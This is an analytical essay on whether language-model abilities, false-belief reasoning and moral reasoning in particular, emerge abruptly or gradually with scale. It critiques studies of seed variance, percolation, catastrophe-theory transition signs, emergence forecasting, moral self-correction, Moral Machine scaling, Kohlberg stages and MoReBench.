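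Because training a large model 80 times from scratch would be far too expensive, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random parameters, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into one group that scored near 0% and another that scored 25% or above. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or above. The loss on the right answers also formed clusters in the smaller model (p < 0.001).

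However, guessing gets 25% on these four-option questions. The groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in the required format, not in how much they knew. The experiment shows that chance can produce a jump in a real language model's score, but the jump may be in the model's ability to handle the test format.

Averaging scores across networks can mislead. In a test of English grammar, networks with three layers all scored around 70%, while most networks with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% across 80 networks could therefore mean that all of them scored about 70%, or that 56 scored 100% and 24 scored 0%. In a counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as networks got wider because fewer of them succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving.

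Suppose a study trains one model at each of four increasing sizes, and the models have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of learning an ability. The study has a 71% chance of finding a clean threshold, where every model below some size fails and every model at or above it passes. The threshold is most likely to appear at the third size (34%), but it could appear at the fourth (23%) or the second (15%). There is also a 25% chance that some model will fail after a smaller one has passed.

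Random variation of this kind could explain why OLMo 2 13B did better than the 32-billion-parameter model when Trott and colleagues tested 41 models. It could also explain part of the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters, because each size has only one main training run.

Ten runs per size would help, but they would still have a 5% chance of missing a cluster that contains 26% of models. The ten-run extension of Pythia also includes only models well below the size at which false-belief reasoning appears. Repeating only the later part of training, with the data in a different order, would take less compute. It would show how much the order affects the results, but not how much the starting parameters do.

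### Several abilities changing at once

If a model reorganises internally, more than one ability should change. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* therefore calls an ability emergent only if performance improves nonlinearly on several tasks at once, and does so as the model learns some structure in the data that those tasks require.

Researchers trained a small model on an artificial language with 900 things, 18,000 properties and rules about which go together. The model learned grammar first, after about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, it went from almost never to almost always combining subjects, verbs and objects correctly. Soon afterwards, it suddenly got better at two other tasks, unscrambling sentences and writing sentences with given words. Because the researchers had separately measured how well the model followed the rules, they could connect the jumps to a cause.

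The model then had to learn which descriptions fit which things, including pairs it had never seen together. If it has read that men and lawyers walk, and that men can be tall, it might infer that lawyers can be tall too. The researchers compare this to percolation, in which random links between points at first form small islands, then join into one large network. For *E* things and *K* properties, the share of possible pairs at which the large network appears is about

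$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}}$$

Each class in the main experiment had 90 things and 1,800 properties, so the threshold would be about 402 of its 162,000 possible pairs, or 0.25%. If the number of pairs seen grows in proportion to training, quadrupling the number of properties should double the amount of training needed before the change. Performance on descriptions matched this prediction. But for unscrambling descriptive sentences, the delay grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the properties would make it eight times as long. The researchers have no explanation for this difference.

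In percolation, the largest network grows continuously from zero above the threshold, so the curve has an elbow rather than a step. A sharp change of direction needn't be a surprise, because the theory also predicts when the elbow will appear.

Simultaneous changes are weaker evidence when the measures overlap. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) found that word length, vocabulary and the number of correct words changed together in one small model, but all three describe the same generated text. A shared change may also have an uninteresting cause. In OLMo 2 13B, a growing preference for the original location could explain both the rise in false-belief scores and the fall in true-belief scores. A better test would combine *D* with tasks that have different answers and formats, such as naming who saw an event, and check that grammar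 doesn't improve at the same time.

### Signs of a stage transition

Psychologists faced the same problem with Jean Piaget's theory that children's thinking develops in stages. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, proposed tests based on catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about gradual causes with sudden effects. Their main model relates behaviour *Z* to two causes, *X* and *Y*:

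$$Z^3 - YZ - X = 0$$

When *Y* is zero or negative, *Z* changes continuously with *X*. When *Y* is 3, *Z* has two stable values for every *X* between −2 and 2, and values of *Z* between −1 and 1 are never stable. If *X* rises slowly, *Z* rises gradually to −1 and then jumps to 2 when *X* reaches 2. If *X* then falls, *Z* doesn't jump back until *X* reaches −2.

This model implies eight signs of a transition, which van der Maas and Molenaar take from work by Robert Gilmore. They had children in mind, but each sign has a counterpart in language models:

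| Sign | What researchers could look for in language models |
|---|---|
| Two clusters of scores, with an inaccessible region between them (two signs) | Repeated runs at one size mostly score high or low |
| Sudden jump | The score leaps between closely spaced checkpoints |
| Hysteresis | As the share of stories about beliefs in the training data rises and then falls, the ability appears at a higher share than the one at which it disappears |
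| Divergence | Two nearly identical copies of a checkpoint end up in different clusters |
| Unusual variance | Answers to equivalent stories fluctuate more near the jump |
| Stronger response to disturbance | The same small amount of extra training changes the score more near the jump |
| Slower recovery | After brief training on unrelated text, the score takes longer to return to its previous level |

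The last three can appear before the jump, so they could serve as warnings.

Two clusters of scores are not enough to show a jump. Van der Maas and Molenaar cite a study that tested 560 children aged four to eight on whether they understood that an amount stays the same when its shape changes. Most scored either high or low. But a continuous spurt in development would also leave few children in the middle, and only a real transition should produce other signs as well, such as hysteresis and slower recovery. Zhao and colleagues have good evidence of clusters from networks of the same size with the same amount of training, but they did not test for either of these other signs.

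Psychologists can't test for hysteresis with age, because age can't be reversed. With language models, researchers can change the training data and then reverse the change. Model size is less suitable for this test because catastrophe theory requires the cause to change gradually, and going from 7 to 13 billion parameters isn't gradual. A switch to a new training stage with different data isn't gradual either, so a jump at that point wouldn't count as a transition.

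These criteria are stricter than those of the percolation account, which would count a curve that bends at a threshold and then climbs steadily as emergence if several tasks improved together. Such a curve would lack the two competing states that the catastrophe model requires, so researchers should say which kind of change they are testing for. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar, in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, applied tests from catastrophe theory to a neural network that learned balance-scale problems, so the approach can be used on networks as well as children.

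### Forecasting an ability before it appears

An abrupt change may still be predictable. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast when an ability would appear using only models that didn't yet have it. They described each ability with an elbow:

$$\text{performance} = A\max(E - L, 0) + B$$

*L* is the pretraining loss and *E* is the loss at which performance starts to improve. Fine-tuning a model on a task made the elbow appear at a higher loss, meaning in a weaker model, and more fine-tuning examples moved it further. Snell and colleagues fitted this shift with

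$$E(d) = k(\log d)^{\alpha} + C$$

where *d* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, *α* and *C* are constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that a prompt normally contains, which gave a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true elbow (a nat is the usual unit of loss). By leaving out the later checkpoints, they estimated how far ahead the method could see:

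| Task | Extra compute the forecast could span |
|---|---:|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K school maths | 3.9 times |
| CoLA grammar judgements | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This is impressive for models that were still close to guessing, but 0.1 nats is a large margin. In a separate forecast for a programming test, Snell and colleagues estimated that the ability would appear 0.15 nats beyond the largest LLaMA 2 model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, compared with that model's 70 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

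The method also does not show why fine-tuning works. Fine-tuning might bring out an ability that a small model already has, or it might speed up a change that would otherwise happen later. Only the first possibility would mean that the small model contained a precursor.

None of the four tasks is devoted to social or moral reasoning. MMLU comes closest, because its 57 subjects include moral disputes and moral scenarios, but Snell and colleagues forecast only the overall score. Nobody seems to have studied a dedicated social or moral test with such a forecast, a comparison of smooth and broken curves, a large experiment with repeated seeds, the percolation model or the full set of transition signs. The closest work on false beliefs fits smooth trends without comparing them with broken curves. Trott and colleagues fitted a straight line against the logarithm of model size, and Kouwenhoven and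 colleagues fitted a logistic regression in which each extra billion parameters adds about 0.05 to the log-odds of a correct answer.

OLMo 2 would be a good place to start because its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models were trained on the same mixture of text, which makes their losses comparable. Researchers could fine-tune checkpoints of the smaller model on varying numbers of belief stories, use the results to forecast the loss at which *D* should start to rise without fine-tuning, and check the forecast against the larger model. Half the training stories would need to be true-belief stories, so that the smaller model couldn't improve just by learning to always name the original location.

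## Judging the published claims about moral judgement and moral reasoning

Four published claims about moral abilities and scale seem to contradict one another. The first is that models become able to correct their own bias at 22 billion parameters. The second is that moral judgement improves slowly and steadily with size. The third is that models of every size talk like advanced moral thinkers, and the fourth is that size doesn't predict how well a model reasons about a dilemma. The checks that apply to false-belief results can also show how much of each claim its experiment supports.

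### Correcting bias on request

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested whether models give less biased answers when asked to. They used eight Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. Each model answered with no special instruction, with an instruction to avoid bias, and with that instruction plus a chance to reason in writing first.

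They used three tests:

- BBQ asks, for example, whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The story doesn't say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score is zero if a model's wrong answers favour neither person and 1 if they all follow the stereotype.
- Winogender asks for the missing pronoun in sentences about nurses and other workers. The score is the correlation between the model's probability of a female pronoun and the share of women in each occupation.
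- In the admissions test, a law professor asks whether to accept a student. The score is the change in the probability of "yes" when the student is Black instead of white.

| Test | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Near 0 up to 22B, then rising to about 0.20 | At 175B, bias falls by 43%, or by 84% with written reasoning |
| Winogender | About 0.6 at every size | Lower only from 22B upwards, and near 0 at 175B with written reasoning |
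| Admissions | Near 0 below 52B, then 15 points against Black students at 52B | Near 0 below 52B, then 5 points in favour of Black students at 52B |

Ganguli and colleagues conclude that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters. They believe that models of this size can follow instructions and have learned concepts such as stereotyping.

The BBQ result can't locate a threshold, because the smaller models had almost no measured bias to correct. Their low scores don't show that they were fair, since a model that picked one of the three answers at random would name the grandfather as often as the grandson and have a bias score of zero. Larger models gave the right answer more often in every condition, so the small ones were probably guessing to some extent. Plotting how much the instruction raises accuracy at each size would be more informative.

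BBQ also has a counterpart to the true-belief control, a second version of each story in which an extra sentence gives the answer, for example that the grandson was struggling with the app. Accuracy on these versions was highest without the instruction and lowest with both the instruction and written reasoning. Some of the improvement on the ambiguous stories may therefore come from a general reluctance to name anybody. Adding the accuracy percentages for the two versions and subtracting 100, as with false and true beliefs, would remove that effect.

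Winogender is better evidence of a threshold. Every model had some bias to correct, and the correlation is a graded score, so a pass/fail cutoff didn't create the difference. But each model size had only one training run, and nobody tested whether a smooth curve would fit just as well.

The admissions test suggests a later threshold, and the instruction reversed the direction of discrimination. Without the instruction, the largest model was 3 points less likely to admit Black students. With the instruction and written reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit them. The professor had asked for a recommendation "in no way based on the race or gender of the student", but race affected the model's recommendations more in this condition than without the instruction.

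The amount of RLHF also had a large effect in this test. The instructed 175-billion-parameter model favoured white students by 15 points after 50 steps of RLHF, but favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000 steps. In Winogender, more RLHF made no clear difference.

### The same ability in smaller models

In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested two GPT-2 models with less than a billion parameters, OLMo 1B, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, and Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion. An instruction to avoid bias helped Phi-3 and all the Llama 2 models but made OLMo 1B worse. The GPT-2 models couldn't produce answers in the required format. On BBQ, Phi-3 did better than even the largest Llama 2, with or without the instruction. They put the threshold for moral self-correction at 3.8 billion parameters and attribute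 much of the result to Phi-3's safety training.

This shows that 22 billion parameters isn't a general minimum, but 3.8 billion isn't one either. OLMo 1B and Phi-3 differ in developer, training text and post-training as well as size.

Their most useful experiment varied how explicitly the Winogender instruction stated the expected answer. The vaguest version asked for an answer without bias or gender stereotyping, while the most specific told the model to use the pronoun "they", the only answer scored as fair. With the most specific version, every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters got a perfect score, but the smaller ones did not. Writing "they" on request requires no understanding of stereotypes, so the smaller models failed to follow an instruction, and we can't infer anything from that about their grasp of fairness.

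Results from the reverse instruction support the same conclusion. When Liu and colleagues asked for biased answers, the Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters became more biased on every test. The other two capable models sometimes became less biased, perhaps because their safety training made them resist the instruction.

A second group argues that passing these tests doesn't require moral sensitivity. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in one experiment that an instruction to avoid bias raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on BBQ questions about age from 59% to 87%, or to 99% with written reasoning. But when they asked the model which group in each story was the target of a stereotype, it answered less accurately during self-correction than without it for four of the six kinds of bias. The model also had trouble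 picking the less toxic of two of its own responses, even though self-correction had often made its responses less toxic.

This is reasonable evidence that correcting an answer and recognising what was wrong with it are separate skills. However, a model just instructed not to rely on stereotypes may avoid naming a stereotyped group even if it can identify one. "Innate" is also an odd word for a system that learns everything in training. The narrower conclusion that a model can improve its answer without being able to identify the problem is easier to defend.

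These studies suggest that the 22-billion-parameter threshold was mainly a threshold for following instructions. Size probably affected how well Anthropic's models learned to do this, since all eight received the same human feedback data and only the larger ones responded to instructions in the Winogender test. Better training could have given smaller models the same ability. To test for a separate moral threshold, researchers could give base models of several sizes the same post-training, then compare the instruction to avoid bias with the instruction to write "they". If both instructions start working at the same size, there is no separate threshold to explain.

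### Agreement with average human choices

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave the same kind of dilemma to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The configurations include different versions of the same model, and some models appear both with and without extended reasoning.

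The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as whether the potential victims are humans or pets. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much the probability of sparing a group changes, on average, when only that factor changes. People's values are about 0.6 for sparing humans over pets, 0.5 for the young over the old, 0.3 for people of high status over low, and 0.1 for women over men, according to Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. If *m*<sub>*k*</sub> is a model's value for factor *k* and *h*<sub>*k*</sub> is the human one, the model's distance from people is

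$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k - h_k)^2}$$

A model that chose at random would have a distance of roughly 1.1 to 1.2. Several small models in the earlier study had larger distances. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, whose distances were about 2.0, tended to save the smaller group. So part of the improvement with size comes from losing preferences opposite to people's.

Takemoto found that distance falls with the number of parameters *S* roughly as

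$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Takemoto interprets this as predictable scaling of moral judgement.

The trend looks gradual, but the evidence for this particular formula is weak. Takemoto prefers it because it has an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.47 for a curve in which the distance itself falls in proportion to the logarithm of size. R² is the share of variation in an outcome that a curve accounts for:

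$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the outcome for model *i*, *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> the curve's prediction and *ȳ* the average outcome. The outcome is log *D* in the first case and *D* in the second, so the two values are shares of the variation in different quantities. The size of an error also depends on the scale. Predicting 1.8 for a model at 2.0 and predicting 0.6 for a model at 0.8 are equally bad on the ordinary scale, but on the logarithmic scale the second error is nearly three times as large. A fair comparison would convert the first curve's predictions back into distances and check which curve's predictions are closer to the observed distances, preferably on models that neither curve was fitted to.

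Takemoto's curves can be compared fairly only when they predict the same outcome. Replacing raw size with its logarithm raises R² from 0.19 to 0.50 for log *D* and from 0.16 to 0.47 for *D*, so the logarithm is clearly the better predictor. But all four curves are smooth, so fitting them can't rule out a jump, and pooling many model families could hide one.

Size also leaves a lot of the variation in distance unexplained. In Ahmad and Takemoto's study, Llama 3 8B had a distance of 0.8 and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, had a distance of 1.6. Takemoto's formula associates a twofold gap with a thousandfold difference in size, yet the two models have the same number of parameters. Takemoto's estimates imply that extended reasoning reduces the distance too, by about 30% at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion. For a 10-billion-parameter model, that is about the same reduction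 as a tenfold increase in size.

Takemoto tried to separate the effect of size from those of model family and release date, and the trend remained after adjusting for both. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so an effect of date had little time to appear. The sizes of the proprietary models are estimates. Takemoto also chose instruction-tuned models wherever possible, because base models often gave unusable answers, so the results reflect pretraining and post-training combined.

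### Why matching people isn't reasoning

Even if a model perfectly matched people's average choices, that would be evidence about its moral judgement, not its moral reasoning. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would reproduce their common mistakes, so we wouldn't call it good at maths.

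The distance measure has a similar problem, because people's average choices aren't a moral standard. If a model matched those choices except that it ignored status, fitness and gender, many people would consider it an improvement, but its distance would be about 0.37 instead of zero. The measure also treats very different faults as equal. A model that ignored whether the victims were humans or pets but otherwise matched people would have a distance of 0.6. So would a model whose preferences matched people's except that four were too strong by 0.3 each.

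Two models can also make the same choice for different reasons. One might save a doctor over a criminal because doctors save lives, and another because criminals deserve less protection. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored the reasons models gave in 640 such dilemmas, from −1 if they all concerned duties and rights to +1 if they all concerned outcomes. Within several model families, smaller models cited outcomes more than larger ones did. Models also tended to cite duties when they reasoned before choosing and outcomes when they explained their choice afterwards.

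This is a graded measure of reasons, which Takemoto's study lacks. But neither end of the scale is better, so a change with size isn't necessarily an improvement. And if the order of the question changes the reasons, some of them may be justifications that had little influence on the choice.

### Kohlberg's stages

Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development by asking people to explain their answers to dilemmas. In the best known, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford for his dying wife. Kohlberg classified people's reasons, not their verdicts, into six stages that he thought people go through in order. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used these stages to classify responses from 13 language models. The reasons below are illustrative, and the human percentages are the rough figures Kasat and colleagues use for comparison.

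| Stage | What matters | A possible reason | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | Heinz could go to prison | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | He would be lonely without her | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | A good husband would steal it | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Law and social order | Society can't work if people steal | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Rights and the purpose of laws | Property law shouldn't override the right to life | 55% | 15% |
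| 6 | Universal principles | Anyone should save a life, even a stranger's | 31% | 5% |

The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and each responded to six dilemmas under three kinds of prompt. Another language model assigned each response a stage of moral reasoning. Each model's average stage was between 5.00 and 6.00, and size group accounted for only about 5% of the variation in scores.

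Kasat and colleagues call their interpretation "moral ventriloquism", meaning that post-training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the development that such language reflects in people. They expected models with genuine moral reasoning to reason at different stages for different dilemmas and come to resemble human adults, who are mostly at Stage 4.

The stage scores can't test this interpretation. A model that reasoned very well about morality would also score 5 or 6, and the fact that most adults stop at Stage 4 is no obvious reason to expect a model to stop there. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that post-training rewards much the same language that defines the highest stages, which makes the argument partly circular. The models that assigned the stages had similar training, so they may have scored that language too highly.

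As a partial check, Kasat and colleagues point to Qwen3-30B Coder, which they expected to have had less training in moral language. They report that it had a sparser moral vocabulary and a lower average stage than comparable general-purpose models. But its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 for Qwen3-32B, the general-purpose model closest to it in size. The stage scores therefore don't support the vocabulary result, though that result may still hold.

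The paper also describes the models as almost robotically consistent across dilemmas. Their stages of moral reasoning hardly varied, but their choices did. Models nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas and nearly always followed it in one about whether a doctor should tell the truth, so they can't have been giving the same response regardless of the problem. A person with firm principles might also appeal to rights in all six cases and reach different verdicts.

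The most direct evidence for ventriloquism is what Kasat and colleagues call moral decoupling, in which some models justified their choices with Stage 5 or 6 reasons but chose actions that the paper classed as Stage 3 or 4. This mismatch is not worrying, because Kohlberg's stages apply to reasons rather than actions, and people can defend either choice at any stage. For example, a doctor might tell a patient the truth because the hospital requires it or because the patient has a right to know.

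A better test would change a morally relevant fact and check whether the verdict and the reasons change with it. Kilov and colleagues come closer to this. On published dilemmas, which make the morally relevant facts obvious, human judges generally rated models' answers at least as highly as those of ordinary people. When Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. This result is better evidence that fluent moral language can conceal a weakness than high stage scores are.

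### The jump in the appendix

In an appendix, Kasat and colleagues describe patterns that they consider more consistent with abrupt than smooth scaling. One is a bend, at about 32 billion parameters, in the relationship between model size and average stage. But average stage rises more slowly with size after the bend, so the bend doesn't mark the appearance of an ability. Only four of the models are that small, they come from three developers, and their scores don't rise steadily with size. Qwen3-32B, the model at the bend, has the lowest average in the study.

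The other pattern comes from a table of transitions. Kasat and colleagues ordered the models by size and calculated how often a response at one stage in one model was paired with each stage in the next. Stage 4 was followed by Stage 6 in 64% of cases, mostly skipping Stage 5, which they say suggests "a discontinuous jump".

In the paper's breakdown by model, however, only Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o gave any Stage 4 responses, at 11% each. Across all 13 models, that comes to less than 2% of responses, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% reported elsewhere in the paper. The next models in order of size are GPT-OSS-120B, with 28% of its responses at Stage 6, and Qwen3-235B, with 100%. Those two figures average exactly 64%, so the apparent jump seems to come from which two models happen to be next on the list. Neither is a larger version of the model before it.

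More fundamentally, the study includes no models below 8 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter model already averages 5.17. Whether Stage 5 language appears suddenly or develops gradually, all or most of the change happens in models smaller than those Kasat and colleagues tested. Their results show that modern post-trained models produce this language over a wide range of sizes, but not how they came to do so.

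### Quality of written reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures the quality of moral reasoning without assuming that a dilemma has one right answer. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might require a response to mention a particular person's interests or explain a trade-off. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential.

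*MoReBench* scores a model's written reasoning by which criteria it satisfies. To check that the scoring doesn't favour one conclusion, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. *MoReBench* is therefore the only one of the four studies that measures how well a model weighs considerations.

One part of the score, called logical process, concerns how the reasoning connects and balances different considerations. These are the percentages of its criteria that models satisfied, for the five families with more than one size:

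| Family | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 26.9 | 33.2 | 28.4 |
| Claude 4 | 43.3 | – | 51.1 |
| GPT-oss | 47.0 | – | 54.5 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 65.1 | – | 64.7 |

Chiu and colleagues conclude that scaling laws fail to predict moral reasoning. On the overall score, the largest model did best only in the Qwen3 family, and by less than half a point. The middle model did best in the GPT-5 and Gemini families, and the smallest did best in the other three families.

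They also suggest why. A small model may have to write out every step, while a large one can do some of the work internally. The small model then satisfies more criteria because it writes more, not because it reasons better. To allow for this, they also calculate a length-corrected score:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{score} \times \frac{1000}{\text{average length in characters}}$$

With this correction, the largest model comes first in every family except Gemini. But the correction is large enough to reverse rankings. A model that scored 60 with 6,000 characters would end up with 10, below the 15 of a model that scored 45 with 3,000 characters. Writing half as much doubles the score if the content is equally good, so the measure may reward brevity as much as insight. Whether size helps therefore depends on how length should count, which can't be determined from these results.

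Another problem is that closed models such as GPT-5 usually provide only a summary of their reasoning, so differences within the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families may partly reflect how those summaries are written. The two open families avoid this problem, but each has only two sizes, which is too few to show whether a change with scale is sudden or gradual.

Chiu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between their moral reasoning scores and scores on tests of maths, coding and general knowledge (about −0.25 to 0.22). But with only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 could plausibly reflect a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, so it's too early to conclude that moral reasoning is independent of other abilities.

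The study shows that the largest model in a modern family doesn't always write the most thorough moral reasoning. But all 14 models had post-training for extended reasoning, and even the smaller ones were highly capable, so the results can't establish whether the ability to reason this way appeared suddenly or gradually in weaker models.

### How all four results can hold

Two hypothetical models from one family have 8 and 80 billion parameters. Both appeal to the right to life when asked about the Heinz dilemma, so both score at Stage 5. The larger model's choices are somewhat closer to the human average across thousands of car accident scenarios. It also responds better to a request to avoid stereotypes, because it follows instructions better. But the smaller model writes longer explanations and mentions more of the considerations on an expert's list.

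These findings don't contradict each other because the four studies measure different things: the vocabulary of moral arguments, agreement with popular verdicts, obedience to an instruction, and thoroughness in writing. Each can change differently with model size. Even if all four measured a single moral ability, the studies could disagree because they cover different ranges and kinds of models.

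### The missing study

None of the four studies tracks moral reasoning in base models as they scale, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Such a study would need a graded score that doesn't depend on an agreed verdict. Such a score is possible because people who disagree about what to do often agree about which facts matter.

For example, suppose Priya is hurrying to keep a promise when she sees that a man has collapsed. In one version nobody else has noticed him, and in another a nurse is already treating him. People may disagree about how much the promise counts, but nearly everyone would agree the nurse's presence makes it less important for Priya to stop. A matched pair would change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the man's coat.

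Let *ℓ* be the log-odds that the model completes "Priya should" with "stop" instead of "keep walking". Then a simple score is

$$M = (\ell_{\text{alone}} - \ell_{\text{nurse}}) - |\ell_{\text{blue coat}} - \ell_{\text{green coat}}|$$

A model scores zero or less if it always prefers "stop" or reacts equally to any change. A positive score means that the relevant fact had a larger effect than other changes, in the expected direction. Other stories would need a nurse whose presence makes it more important to stop, for instance because she needs help, to avoid rewarding a simple link between the word "nurse" and one answer.

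This score measures sensitivity to a single reason, which is only the first step in reasoning. To test whether a model weighs reasons against each other, researchers could also vary what Priya has promised to do, such as meeting a friend for lunch or bringing insulin to her father. A model that weighs reasons sensibly should be less inclined to choose stopping when she is bringing insulin, especially if the nurse is there. Researchers could also test which fact the model treats as the explanation for the choice by comparing the probabilities of two short endings after "because". Base models can do this without writing an essay. Some scenarios should also hide the important fact among irrelevant details, as Kilov and colleagues did.

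The OLMo 2 checkpoints would be a good starting point, with closely spaced ones wherever *M* begins to rise. The activations of the 1-billion-parameter model already contain information about moral words and contexts early in training, which may be a precursor that researchers can track. At each checkpoint, researchers should also ask the model simple questions about the story, such as whether anyone is helping the man. If *M* rises only when the model starts answering these correctly, poor reading comprehension was probably keeping *M* low.

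Researchers would then need to compare smooth and broken fits to the curves for *M* and repeat the runs, as they would for any other suspected jump. Finally, they could give base models of every size identical post-training and repeat the tests. This would show how much of the change came from pretraining, and whether post-training improves sensitivity to moral reasons or mainly teaches a model to talk about them.
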